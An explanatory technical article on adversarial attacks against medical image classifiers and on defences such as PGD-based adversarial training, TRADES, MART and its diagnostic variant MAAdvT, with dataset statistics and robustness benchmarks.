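# Misclassification-aware and multi-perturbation adversarial training for diagnostic image models

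## Diagnostic image models, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A diagnostic image model is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up photograph of a mole, and returns a probability for each condition it covers. Clinics already use some of these models. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without needing a specialist to interpret the result.

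An attacker can make a diagnostic model, like other image classifiers, misclassify an image by altering it in ways too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, rate it the most effective defence available. One variant, misclassification-aware adversarial training, gives more weight to images the model already gets wrong. Another, multi-perturbation adversarial training, varies the attacks that produce the training images.

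### From image to probabilities

A network receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In an ordinary 8-bit file, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides it by 255 to give a value from 0 to 1. The network passes these values through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class. Training adjusts the weights in all these sums, which are written together as θ.

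The model then turns its logits into probabilities with a function that depends on the task. In a multi-class task, each image belongs to exactly one of several classes, such as one of four grades of disease, and the model uses the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The probabilities always sum to one, so raising one lowers the combined probability of the others. A binary task is the same with two classes, such as benign and malignant.

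In a multi-label task, an image may show several diseases at once, or none. Softmax is unsuitable here because it forces the probabilities to sum to 1, while a single X-ray can show both pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, label each image with a list of zeros and ones, one entry per disease, with all zeros for an image that shows none of them. A model for this task typically applies a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to each logit z, which gives a separate probability for each disease. An attacker then has more ways to cause errors, and can erase a true finding, add a false one, or do both in the same image.

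The standard measure of a model's error during training is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single-label task is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Most of the attacks below keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the image to change the image in the direction that raises the loss.

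### ISIC, Messidor and ChestX-ray14

Most of the evidence on misclassification-aware and multi-perturbation adversarial training comes from three public image collections, one for each type of task. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used skin images for a binary model (IPMI2019-AttnMel), eye images for a multi-class model (Inception_v3) and chest X-rays for a multi-label model (CheXNet).

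The skin images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which keeps an archive of dermoscopic images, magnified pictures taken with an instrument that eliminates the reflection from the skin's surface. ISIC has released several datasets. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (Gutman, Codella and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2016 challenge set, which has 900 training and 379 test images labelled benign or malignant. The 2018 set has 10,015 training images in seven categories. Researchers sometimes merge these into two, melanoma and everything else, as in *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026). Xu and colleagues do not say which release they used, but nearly all the accuracies they list for a set of comparison networks on melanoma match a whole number of correct classifications out of 379 (83.64%,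 for instance, is 317 out of 379). This strongly suggests that they used the 2016 test set.

Published counts of melanomas in the 2016 images conflict. Gutman and colleagues report that 30.3% of the training images, or 273, are malignant, while *Bi-directional Dermoscopic Feature Learning and Multi-scale Consistent Decision Fusion* (2020) reports 173 melanomas among the 900 training images and 75 among the 379 test images. The lower count is almost certainly right, because it fits the top classification result that Gutman and colleagues report. That result has an accuracy of 0.855, a sensitivity (share of melanomas found) of 0.507 and a specificity (share of benign lesions cleared) of 0.941. Correctly classifying 38 of 75 melanomas and 286 of 304 benign lesions gives these figures, whereas a test set with 30% melanomas cannot produce them. *Hybrid Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for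 Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) reports that the selection process removed 273 of an initial 1,552 images, so the number of removed images and the number of malignant ones may have been confused.

Of the 379 images, 304 are benign, so a model that labels every image benign has an accuracy of 80.2% but finds no melanoma. The top challenge entry's accuracy was about five percentage points higher.

Messidor is a collection of 1,200 photographs of the back of the eye for research on diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Three ophthalmology departments took the photographs before 2007. Each image comes with a medical diagnosis but no outline of the lesions (Decencière, Zhang and colleagues, 2014, *Feedback on a Publicly Distributed Image Database*). Grades run from 0 (no retinopathy) to 3 (severe). After removing 13 duplicates, *2D alpha-shapes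 to quantify retinal microvasculature morphology* counts 547, 149, 239 and 252 images in the four grades. Always answering "no retinopathy" would be right 46% of the time, so the imbalance is milder than in the skin images.

Messidor-2 is a different collection from Messidor. It has 1,748 images on a five-grade scale. *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021) reports that 58.3% of the gradable images show no retinopathy and 2.0% show the most advanced form. Researchers now often use Messidor-2 to test models trained on other images, as in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, so accuracy on one collection is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

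ChestX-ray14 is far larger, with 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. It extends the eight-disease collection of Wang and colleagues to 14 findings. Software extracted the labels from the written reports. Its precision and recall were both 94.4% on 900 reports that two annotators checked by hand. This check measured how well the labels matched the reports, but not whether the reports were accurate.

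The imbalance here is severe. Infiltration, the most common finding, has 19,871 images, while hernia has 227, or about one image in 494. More than half of the X-rays (60,412) show none of the 14 findings. Only about 5% of all the labels are positive, so a model that always predicts "absent" is roughly 95% accurate. Wang and colleagues found that their networks had difficulty learning the positive cases in the original eight-disease version, so they multiplied the loss on positive labels by a larger factor. For pneumonia, this raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.516 to 0.633. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

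### Adversarial examples and threat models

An attacker changes an image x, whose correct label is y, by adding a perturbation δ, an array of small changes with the same dimensions as x. Dong and colleagues define the result x′ = x + δ as an adversarial example if the model's answer for x′ differs from y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make.

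What the budget allows depends on how one measures distance. Researchers mostly use one of three norms:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. It limits every value separately and lets the attacker change all of them.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary geometric distance.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so it limits the total amount of alteration however the attacker spreads it.

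The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 measures can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. Consider a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every one of its 150,528 values by 4/255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.016, an ℓ2 size of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,361. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, all three sizes are 1. The second perturbation is 64 times larger than the first by the ℓ∞ measure, but about 2,400 times smaller by the ℓ1 measure. A model that withstands one kind of change may well fail under the other.

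Most work on diagnostic models uses the ℓ∞ norm, often with ε = 4/255. This lets an attacker change each of a pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 116 to 124. The change is at most 1.6% of the full range, which a person looking at a skin lesion would hardly notice.

Budgets from two papers are comparable only if both refer to the same scale. Many pipelines subtract a mean from each value and divide by a standard deviation before the image enters the network. Xu and colleagues do this for chest X-rays, using the statistics of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Those standard deviations are about 0.225, so a budget of 4/255 applied after this step would change the original image by less than one grey level out of 255.

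Why should such small changes matter? One explanation, which Dong and colleagues trace to Ian Goodfellow and co-workers, is that networks behave in a nearly linear way over short distances, and that a great many tiny effects add up. Imagine a purely linear model in which each of the 150,528 values has a weight of plus or minus 0.001. An attacker who moves every value by 4/255 in the direction of its weight raises the logit by 2.36. That is enough to take a probability of malignancy from 0.24 to 0.76. Random noise of the same size, with signs chosen by coin toss, would typically move the logit by about 0.006. The harm comes from the choice of direction, and for this reason a model's tolerance of ordinary noise is poor evidence that it can resist an attacker. (A further explanation concerns nonrobust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.)

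A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success. The norm and the budget define the permitted changes. Success may mean any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack), such as the diagnosis that would support a false insurance claim. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must work from the network's answers or build attacks on a substitute network. Attacks built on a substitute often fool the original too, since the same perturbation can fool several networks.

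Dong and colleagues consider black-box attacks the more serious issue in practice. Few outsiders will have the weights of a hospital's system, but white-box attacks are still plausible, since the trained weights of two of the three models that Xu and colleagues attacked were available online. White-box tests are also more demanding. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reject a defence that trains on black-box attacks from similar networks, because an attacker with full access can still reliably find examples that defeat it.

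### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the basis of their own defence. It looks for a point within the budget where the loss is high, in four stages:

1. Start at a random point within the budget: x′₀ = x + u, where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in the current image. Its sign gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss.
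3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip: return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Then go back to stage 2, for a set number of steps.

In one formula, with L for the loss and t for the step number:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip[ x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ; x′ₜ, y)) ]

The following example traces three values of an image on a 0 to 255 scale, with ε = 4 and α = 2. The gradient signs are invented.

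| Stage | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 120 | 200 | 2 |
| Permitted range | 116 to 124 | 196 to 204 | 0 to 6 |
| Random start | 121 | 198 | 1 |
| Step 1 | sign +, to 123 | sign −, to 196 | sign −, to −1; clip to 0 |
| Step 2 | sign +, to 125; clip to 124 | sign −, to 194; clip to 196 | sign +, to 2 |
| Step 3 | sign +, to 126; clip to 124 | sign +, to 198 | sign +, to 4 |

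Value A reaches its upper limit and stays there. Value B reaches its lower limit and then rises again, because the gradient changes as the rest of the image changes. The budget would allow value C to drop to −2, but no pixel can be darker than 0. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value that affects the loss slightly moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This does not disadvantage the attacker under an ℓ∞ budget, because changing one value does not reduce how much any other can change.

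The number of steps affects the strength of the attack as much as the budget does. Xu and colleagues used settings from one step at ε = 2/255 to 60 steps at ε = 10/255, and four steps at 4/255 were enough to reduce the accuracy of their undefended skin and eye models to zero. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close. Madry and colleagues restarted it from many random points and found that it often ended at solutions of comparable quality. This is good evidence for the networks they examined, but it would be much weaker for a network whose gradients lead the search in the wrong direction.

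Xu and colleagues also tried a different kind of attack, generative adversarial perturbations (GAP). The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for any image, then scales the output to fit the budget and adds it to the image. Training the generator is slow, but attacking a new image then takes only one pass through it, with no search.

### The min-max objective and TRADES

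Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Standard adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it, puts an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner problem, the maximum, keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each image. In practice, PGD performs this search. The outer problem, the minimum, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two for each batch, so the attacks adapt as the network changes. An attack of four steps needs four extra gradient calculations before each weight update, which makes training take about five times as much computing time.

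This objective uses clean images only as starting points, and accuracy on them can suffer. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, applied it to knee MRI scans, lung CT scans and chest X-rays. The AUC fell significantly on the two smaller datasets, the knee and lung scans, and fell less with 191,027 chest X-rays. To explain the drop, they approximate the inner maximum for small perturbations as the clean loss plus terms that grow with the slope and curvature of the loss around the image. Minimising it therefore flattens the loss, which makes the model steadier, but too much flattening may make the model miss fine details that distinguish classes.

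TRADES, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes this tension explicit. It begins by splitting the robust error, the share of images that a model gets wrong when an attacker may use the full budget, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right, but which lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted perturbation can push them across. The two parts call for different remedies, so the loss has a term for each. In the form now common it is

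L(θ; x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It penalises any change in the model's answer between the clean and the perturbed image. The factor β sets the exchange rate: a larger β buys stability at the cost of clean accuracy.

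Suppose a model gives a benign lesion a probability of 0.9 of being benign, and an attack reduces this to 0.6. The first term of the loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the loss penalizes the drop in probability even though the diagnosis is still correct. If the attack reduces the probability to 0.2, the divergence rises to 1.146.

The second term does not include the correct label. As *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains, the attack that produces x′ also uses the divergence, taking a few PGD steps to increase it. (That paper puts p(x′) first in the divergence, which gives somewhat different values because KL is not symmetric.) The stability term therefore rewards consistent predictions, whether or not they are correct, and only the first term depends on the label. When the model already misclassifies an image, the stability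 term rewards it for giving the same wrong answer on x′.

Both objectives assume that every training image should be treated the same way. Standard adversarial training attacks correctly classified and misclassified lesion images in the same way, and TRADES applies the same β to both. But an adversarial example is meant to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Xu and colleagues point out that it is unclear what an adversarial example would be for an image the model already misclassifies.

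The other assumption is that a single budget, chosen before training, will work throughout. If ε is too small, the model has little protection against stronger attacks, and if it is too large, accuracy drops. Published choices differ widely. Han and colleagues, for example, trained their chest X-ray model with ε = 0.005, less than a third of 4/255. In 2021 Xu and colleagues addressed both assumptions for diagnostic models. For the first, they used misclassification-aware adversarial training (MAAdvT), which they adapted from a 2020 method for everyday images. For the second, they used multi-perturbations adversarial training (MPAdvT), which draws the budget and the number of attack steps at random.

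## Training that gives more weight to misclassified images

Standard adversarial training attacks every training image in the same way, including those the model already misclassifies, even though these cannot become adversarial examples in the strict sense. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* whether misclassified images matter as much for robustness as correctly classified ones, and their answer led to misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART).

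### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Wang, Zou and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first gave an eight-layer network standard adversarial training with ε = 8/255 and ten PGD steps. This network classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 of 50,000, formed one group, and an equal number of correctly classified images formed a second. They then retrained the same network several times. Each time, they changed only how they treated one group, then attacked the test images with 20 PGD steps.

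| Change to one group | Effect if the group is the misclassified images | Effect if the group is the correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the images without perturbing them | Robustness drops drastically | Robustness drops slightly |
| Attack them with a single gradient step instead of ten | Almost none | Robustness tends to drop |
| Add a term to the loss that penalises unstable predictions | Robustness rises significantly | Robustness rises, but less |

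The paper plots these results over the course of training but does not state the size of the differences. The curves still show that misclassified images need some perturbation, that the quality of the attack on them hardly matters, and that the loss matters a good deal. MART therefore keeps the same attack and changes the loss.

This design does not separate the effect of being misclassified from the effect of being hard. The misclassified images are also hard, whereas most images that a network classifies correctly are easy. A comparison with images that the network only just classifies correctly would have separated the two effects. Without it, the experiment supports special treatment for hard images at least as well as for misclassified ones, and several later methods focus on hard images.

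### From counting errors to a loss

The derivation starts from a simple count of errors. Write h(x) for the class the model assigns to a clean image x, x′ for the attacked version and y for the correct label. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A correctly classified image adds the usual adversarial risk:

1[h(x′) ≠ y]

A misclassified image adds this and a second term, which counts any change in the model's answer:

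1[h(x′) ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)]

The reasoning behind the second term is that the first may be out of reach. If the model cannot classify the clean image, asking it to classify the attacked one is asking a lot, but it can at least learn to give a steady answer. Correctly classified images do not need the second term, because for them h(x) = y and the two terms are the same. Averaged over n images, the whole risk is

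(1/n) Σ { 1[h(x′) ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y] }

Suppose the model assigns grade 1 to an eye photograph whose true grade is 2. If the attack leaves the prediction at grade 1, the risk is 1. If the attack changes the prediction to grade 3, the risk is 2.

A binary task has only one wrong answer for each image. When the model calls a benign mole malignant, an attacker can do no worse than keep that prediction, so h(x) and h(x′) agree and the extra term is zero. For melanoma classification, the risk that motivates MART is therefore identical to the ordinary adversarial risk. Anything MART adds for this task must come from the next step, which replaces the three counts with smooth functions that gradient descent can optimize.

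In place of 1[h(x′) ≠ y], MART uses what its authors call boosted cross-entropy:

BCE = −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′))

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second part grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the true grade of an attacked eye photograph. The first part is then 0.92, however the model spreads the remaining 0.6. The second part is 0.22 if the three other grades get 0.2 each, and 0.92 if one of them gets all 0.6. Wang, Zou and colleagues justify the second part by arguing that attacked images need a stronger classifier than clean ones.

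In place of 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)], MART uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists of probabilities, as TRADES does. In place of 1[h(x) ≠ y], it uses 1 − p_y(x), one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean image. The loss for one image is

BCE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

where λ is a constant that sets the strength of the stability term for all images alike. PGD produces x′ by raising the ordinary cross-entropy.

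The factor 1 − p_y(x) is the total probability the network gives to the incorrect classes. This is only loosely tied to whether the network misclassifies the image, so the name "misclassification-aware" is slightly misleading. With several classes, an image with a probability of 0.45 for the correct class is classified correctly if no other class reaches 0.45, and incorrectly if another class has 0.50. Its weight is 0.55 in both cases. Unlike a yes-or-no test, which has no useful gradient, a soft weight changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so training can act on it.

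### What the tests of MART found

Wang, Zou and colleagues tested the components of the loss on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-18, and λ = 6. Removing the weight 1 − p_y(x), the divergence or both made the network significantly less robust. The weight helped throughout training, while the divergence mainly limited overfitting after about epoch 80. Replacing boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy also substantially reduced robustness. Computing the boosted loss on clean images instead of attacked ones led to severe overfitting late in training. Using the divergence to generate the attacks, as TRADES does, brought no benefit.

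Two of these tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Since 1 − p_y(x) is always below one, removing it also strengthens the stability term, so part of the damage may come from a λ that is now too large. This is less of a concern because MART was stable for λ from 0.5 to 50. In the other test, the researchers applied the weighted stability term to a random 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robustness rose steadily. They took this as support for treating misclassified images differently, but because the images were chosen at random, the result shows only that the term helps, not whether it helps because of which images get more weight.

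The main results on CIFAR-10, for ε = 8/255 and λ = 5, were strong. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the last column is designed to push the highest incorrect logit above the correct one, whereas PGD normally raises the cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
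| TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

Against PGD, MART scored eight points higher than standard adversarial training, though it scored a little over one point lower on clean images. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, its gain against PGD was under two points. With a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the final models scored 57.39% with MART, 53.16% with TRADES and 49.31% with standard adversarial training.

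The researchers checked whether the gain was an artefact of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack. Stronger attacks succeeded more often than weak ones, white-box attacks succeeded more often than black-box ones, and SPSA, which does not use the model's gradients, did no better than PGD. These checks were sensible, though later attacks succeeded more often than the ones used here.

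### MAAdvT, the version for diagnostic models

Xu and colleagues brought the idea to medical images as MAAdvT. For each batch of training images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Attack every image x with PGD, using one fixed budget, step size and number of steps, to get x′.
2. Compute the model's probabilities for both x and x′.
3. Compute the stability term R = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x)).
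4. Add it to the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which gives the loss −ln p_y(x′) + λR.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the sum of these losses, and take the next batch.

The loss differs from MART's only in step 4, which uses plain cross-entropy instead of boosted cross-entropy. The same replacement made MART less robust on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so it might also affect robustness on the four grades of diabetic retinopathy. Xu and colleagues do not compare the two kinds of cross-entropy.

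For a binary task it makes almost no difference. With two classes there is one wrong class, and its probability is 1 − p_y(x′). The second part of the boosted loss becomes −ln(1 − (1 − p_y(x′))), which is −ln p_y(x′), the same as the first part. So

BCE = −2 ln p_y(x′) = 2 · CE

and MART's loss is

2 · CE + λ · R = 2 · ( CE + (λ/2) · R )

The MART loss with λ = 5 is therefore twice the MAAdvT loss with λ = 2.5. Under plain gradient descent, the factor of two acts like a doubled learning rate. On skin images, then, MAAdvT is MART with a different value of λ, which Xu and colleagues do not list in their experimental settings.

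The following example uses λ = 5 and two mole images, A and B. The model classifies the clean version of A correctly but misclassifies the clean version of B.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class, clean | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the true class, attacked | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy on the attacked image | 0.511 | 2.303 |
| KL divergence | 0.226 | 0.154 |
| Weight, 1 − p_y(x) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
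| Weighted divergence | 0.023 | 0.108 |
| Weighted divergence × 5 | 0.113 | 0.538 |
| Total loss | 0.624 | 2.840 |

Before weighting, image A has the larger divergence because the attack moved its prediction further. After weighting, image B has the larger stability term. But cross-entropy supplies about four fifths of both totals. It already makes B's loss 4.5 times as large as A's, and the weighted stability term raises this ratio only to 4.6. If both images had a weight of 1, the totals would be 1.64 for A and 3.07 for B, a ratio of 1.9. The main effect of the weighting is therefore to greatly reduce the stability penalty on image A.

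Training follows gradients, so a term's share of the loss does not fully show its effect. With two classes, the cross-entropy pushes the true-class logit of an attacked image (measured relative to the other logit) upwards with a strength of 1 − p_y(x′), and the stability term adds λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · (p_y(x) − p_y(x′)). The cross-entropy contributes 0.40 and the stability term 0.15 for image A, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 for image B. The stability term therefore provides 44% of the push on B, far more than its share of the loss.

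The stability term also acts on the clean image, because the divergence shrinks whichever prediction moves towards the other. For image B, the term's gradient pushes the clean logit down with a strength of 0.83, towards an even more confident wrong answer. Neither MART nor MAAdvT has a separate cross-entropy term on clean images to oppose this. The clean and attacked images are nearly the same, and the network uses the same weights for both, so the combined upward push of 1.60 on the attacked image will usually outweigh the downward push on the clean one. Still, this conflict may be one reason why MART tends to lose clean accuracy.

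### Constant predictors and multi-label tasks

A model that gives the same output for every image is perfectly stable, so its divergence is always zero and the weight has no effect. Only the cross-entropy penalizes such a model, and on unbalanced data that penalty is weak.

On the 2016 skin set, the MAAdvT loss can be lower for a model that ignores the image than for one that classifies every mole correctly. The set has 173 melanomas among 900 training images, so a model that always gives a 19.2% probability of melanoma has an average cross-entropy of 0.489, which no attack can change. Suppose another model gives the true class of every mole a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, as the model above does for image A. It classifies every mole correctly, attacked or not, but its MAAdvT loss is 0.624. Its loss under standard adversarial training, 0.511, is also above 0.489,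 but the stability term widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.13. The loss would fall to 0.105 if the model stayed at 0.9 under attack, but training has to reach that point first. Extra weight for the rarer class would raise the loss of the constant answer, but Xu and colleagues' loss doesn't include it.

Chest X-ray classification poses a different problem because it is a multi-label task. The weight 1 − p_y(x) assumes a single correct class y, and the divergence assumes probabilities that sum to one. Neither assumption holds when an image can have several labels. Xu and colleagues state that MAAdvT is only for single-label classification, and they left it out of their chest experiments. An obvious extension would treat each of the 14 findings as a binary task with its own divergence and weight. But because so few labels are positive, a model that always predicts "absent" would again be hard to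 outperform.

### Other ways of weighting images

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) treated misclassified images separately before MART did. Its method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), does not attack misclassified images and applies the ordinary loss to their clean versions. For each correctly classified image, it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The size of that perturbation is the image's margin. MMA then trains on the image perturbed by exactly that amount, unless the margin already exceeds a chosen maximum. Each image therefore has its own perturbation budget, which rises as the model improves. To find the margin, the algorithm runs PGD once and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the answer changes.

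Ding and colleagues designed MMA to raise average robustness over a range of budgets, so a test at one budget only partly measures what it was designed to do. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested it at 8/255, where its accuracy against PGD was 48.33%, less than one point above standard adversarial training. This fits their finding that leaving misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA does, reduces robustness.

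Other methods keep the budget fixed and multiply the adversarial loss of each image by a weight. In geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), the weight depends on κ, the number of PGD steps for which the image keeps its correct label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all attacked images, and should spend what they have on images near the boundary between classes. Their main formula, for an attack of K steps, is

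w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

Here λ shifts the curve and is unrelated to the λ in MART. With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that is misclassified from the start (κ = 0) has a weight of almost exactly 1. An image that stays correctly classified for five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that stays correctly classified for all ten has a weight of 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on training. Training starts with equal weights and switches to these later, because distances to the boundary mean little while the network is still poor.

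Counting steps is crude, since κ takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a difference in probability, the true class minus the strongest wrong class. Their method, MAIL, turns this difference m into the weight

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( γ · (m − β) ) )

In the version that weights the cross-entropy, γ = 10 and β = −0.5. Under attack, image A has a difference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and image B has 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Their weights are 0.0009 and 0.95, so image B gets about a thousand times the weight of image A, and its cross-entropy is also larger. A second version, MAIL-TRADES, weights only the stability term of TRADES, with γ = 2 and β = 0, which gives image B about twice the weight of image A.

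MART and MAAdvT are closer to the milder version because they keep the full cross-entropy on every image and apply the weight only to the stability term.

### When the label is wrong

All these methods estimate an image's difficulty from the disagreement between the model's prediction and the label, so they count a correct prediction as a mistake when the label is wrong.

Suppose an annotator has labelled a benign mole malignant, and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being benign. MAAdvT then gives the image's stability term a weight of 0.9, instead of the 0.1 it would have with the correct label. The attack raises the loss for the label "malignant", so it increases the predicted probability of benign, say to 0.95. The cross-entropy is then 3.00, and the weighted stability term with λ = 5 adds 0.09. The wrong label therefore does real harm, but nearly all of it comes through the cross-entropy,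 which standard adversarial training also uses.

The problem is worse for methods that multiply the cross-entropy itself. MAIL would give the mislabelled mole a weight of 0.98 and GAIRAT a weight of almost 1, while well-classified, robust images get nearly zero. As the model gets better at recognising benign moles, more of its remaining training goes to the label that contradicts what it has learnt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that one could discard misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but their method gives all misclassified images large weights.

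This danger follows directly from the formulas, but its size in a real medical collection is an open question. There is a partial figure for ChestX-ray14, whose labelling software had a precision of 94.4%, meaning that roughly one positive label in 18 did not match the radiologist's report. However, MAAdvT does not apply to that collection, and Xu and colleagues did not test it on skin or eye images with known labelling errors. The experiments with MART, GAIRAT and MAIL used everyday photographs and digits.

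### How the methods fared against stronger attacks

GAIRAT's advantage over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack used to test it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that, at the end of training, GAIRAT kept 53.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 46.73% for standard adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the model and changed the attack by multiplying the logits by 10 before the softmax while searching for a perturbation. This keeps the ranking of the classes, and so the model's prediction, the same, but strengthens the gradient that the attack follows. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on standard adversarial training, which kept 52.61% accuracy. If each model is tested against whichever version of the attack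 lowers its accuracy more, GAIRAT is about three points behind standard adversarial training.

The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks, and argues that training on one kind of attack should not be expected to protect against every other kind. That is true, but it does not explain the result, because standard adversarial training also uses only PGD and holds up much better. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues with ResNet-18, standard adversarial training had 51.61% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, while GAIRAT had 39.86%. The weighting must be responsible for the difference.

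*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a tougher test that combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports AutoAttack results for most of the methods above, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did a year earlier. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MAIL in the table is the version that weights the cross-entropy.

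| Training | Kanai and colleagues, ResNet-18 type | Wang, Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Kanai and colleagues, WideResNet | Wang, Liu and colleagues, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.0% | 44.9% | 51.9% | 48.5% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 48.1% | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| MART | 46.9% | 48.4% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 44.2% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 33.4% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
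| MMA | 37.2% | – | 43.1% | – |

Both groups find that GAIRAT performs badly and that weighting the cross-entropy with MAIL works no better than using equal weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend MAIL-TRADES instead, which reached 50.6% with ResNet-18 and 53.9% with the larger network.

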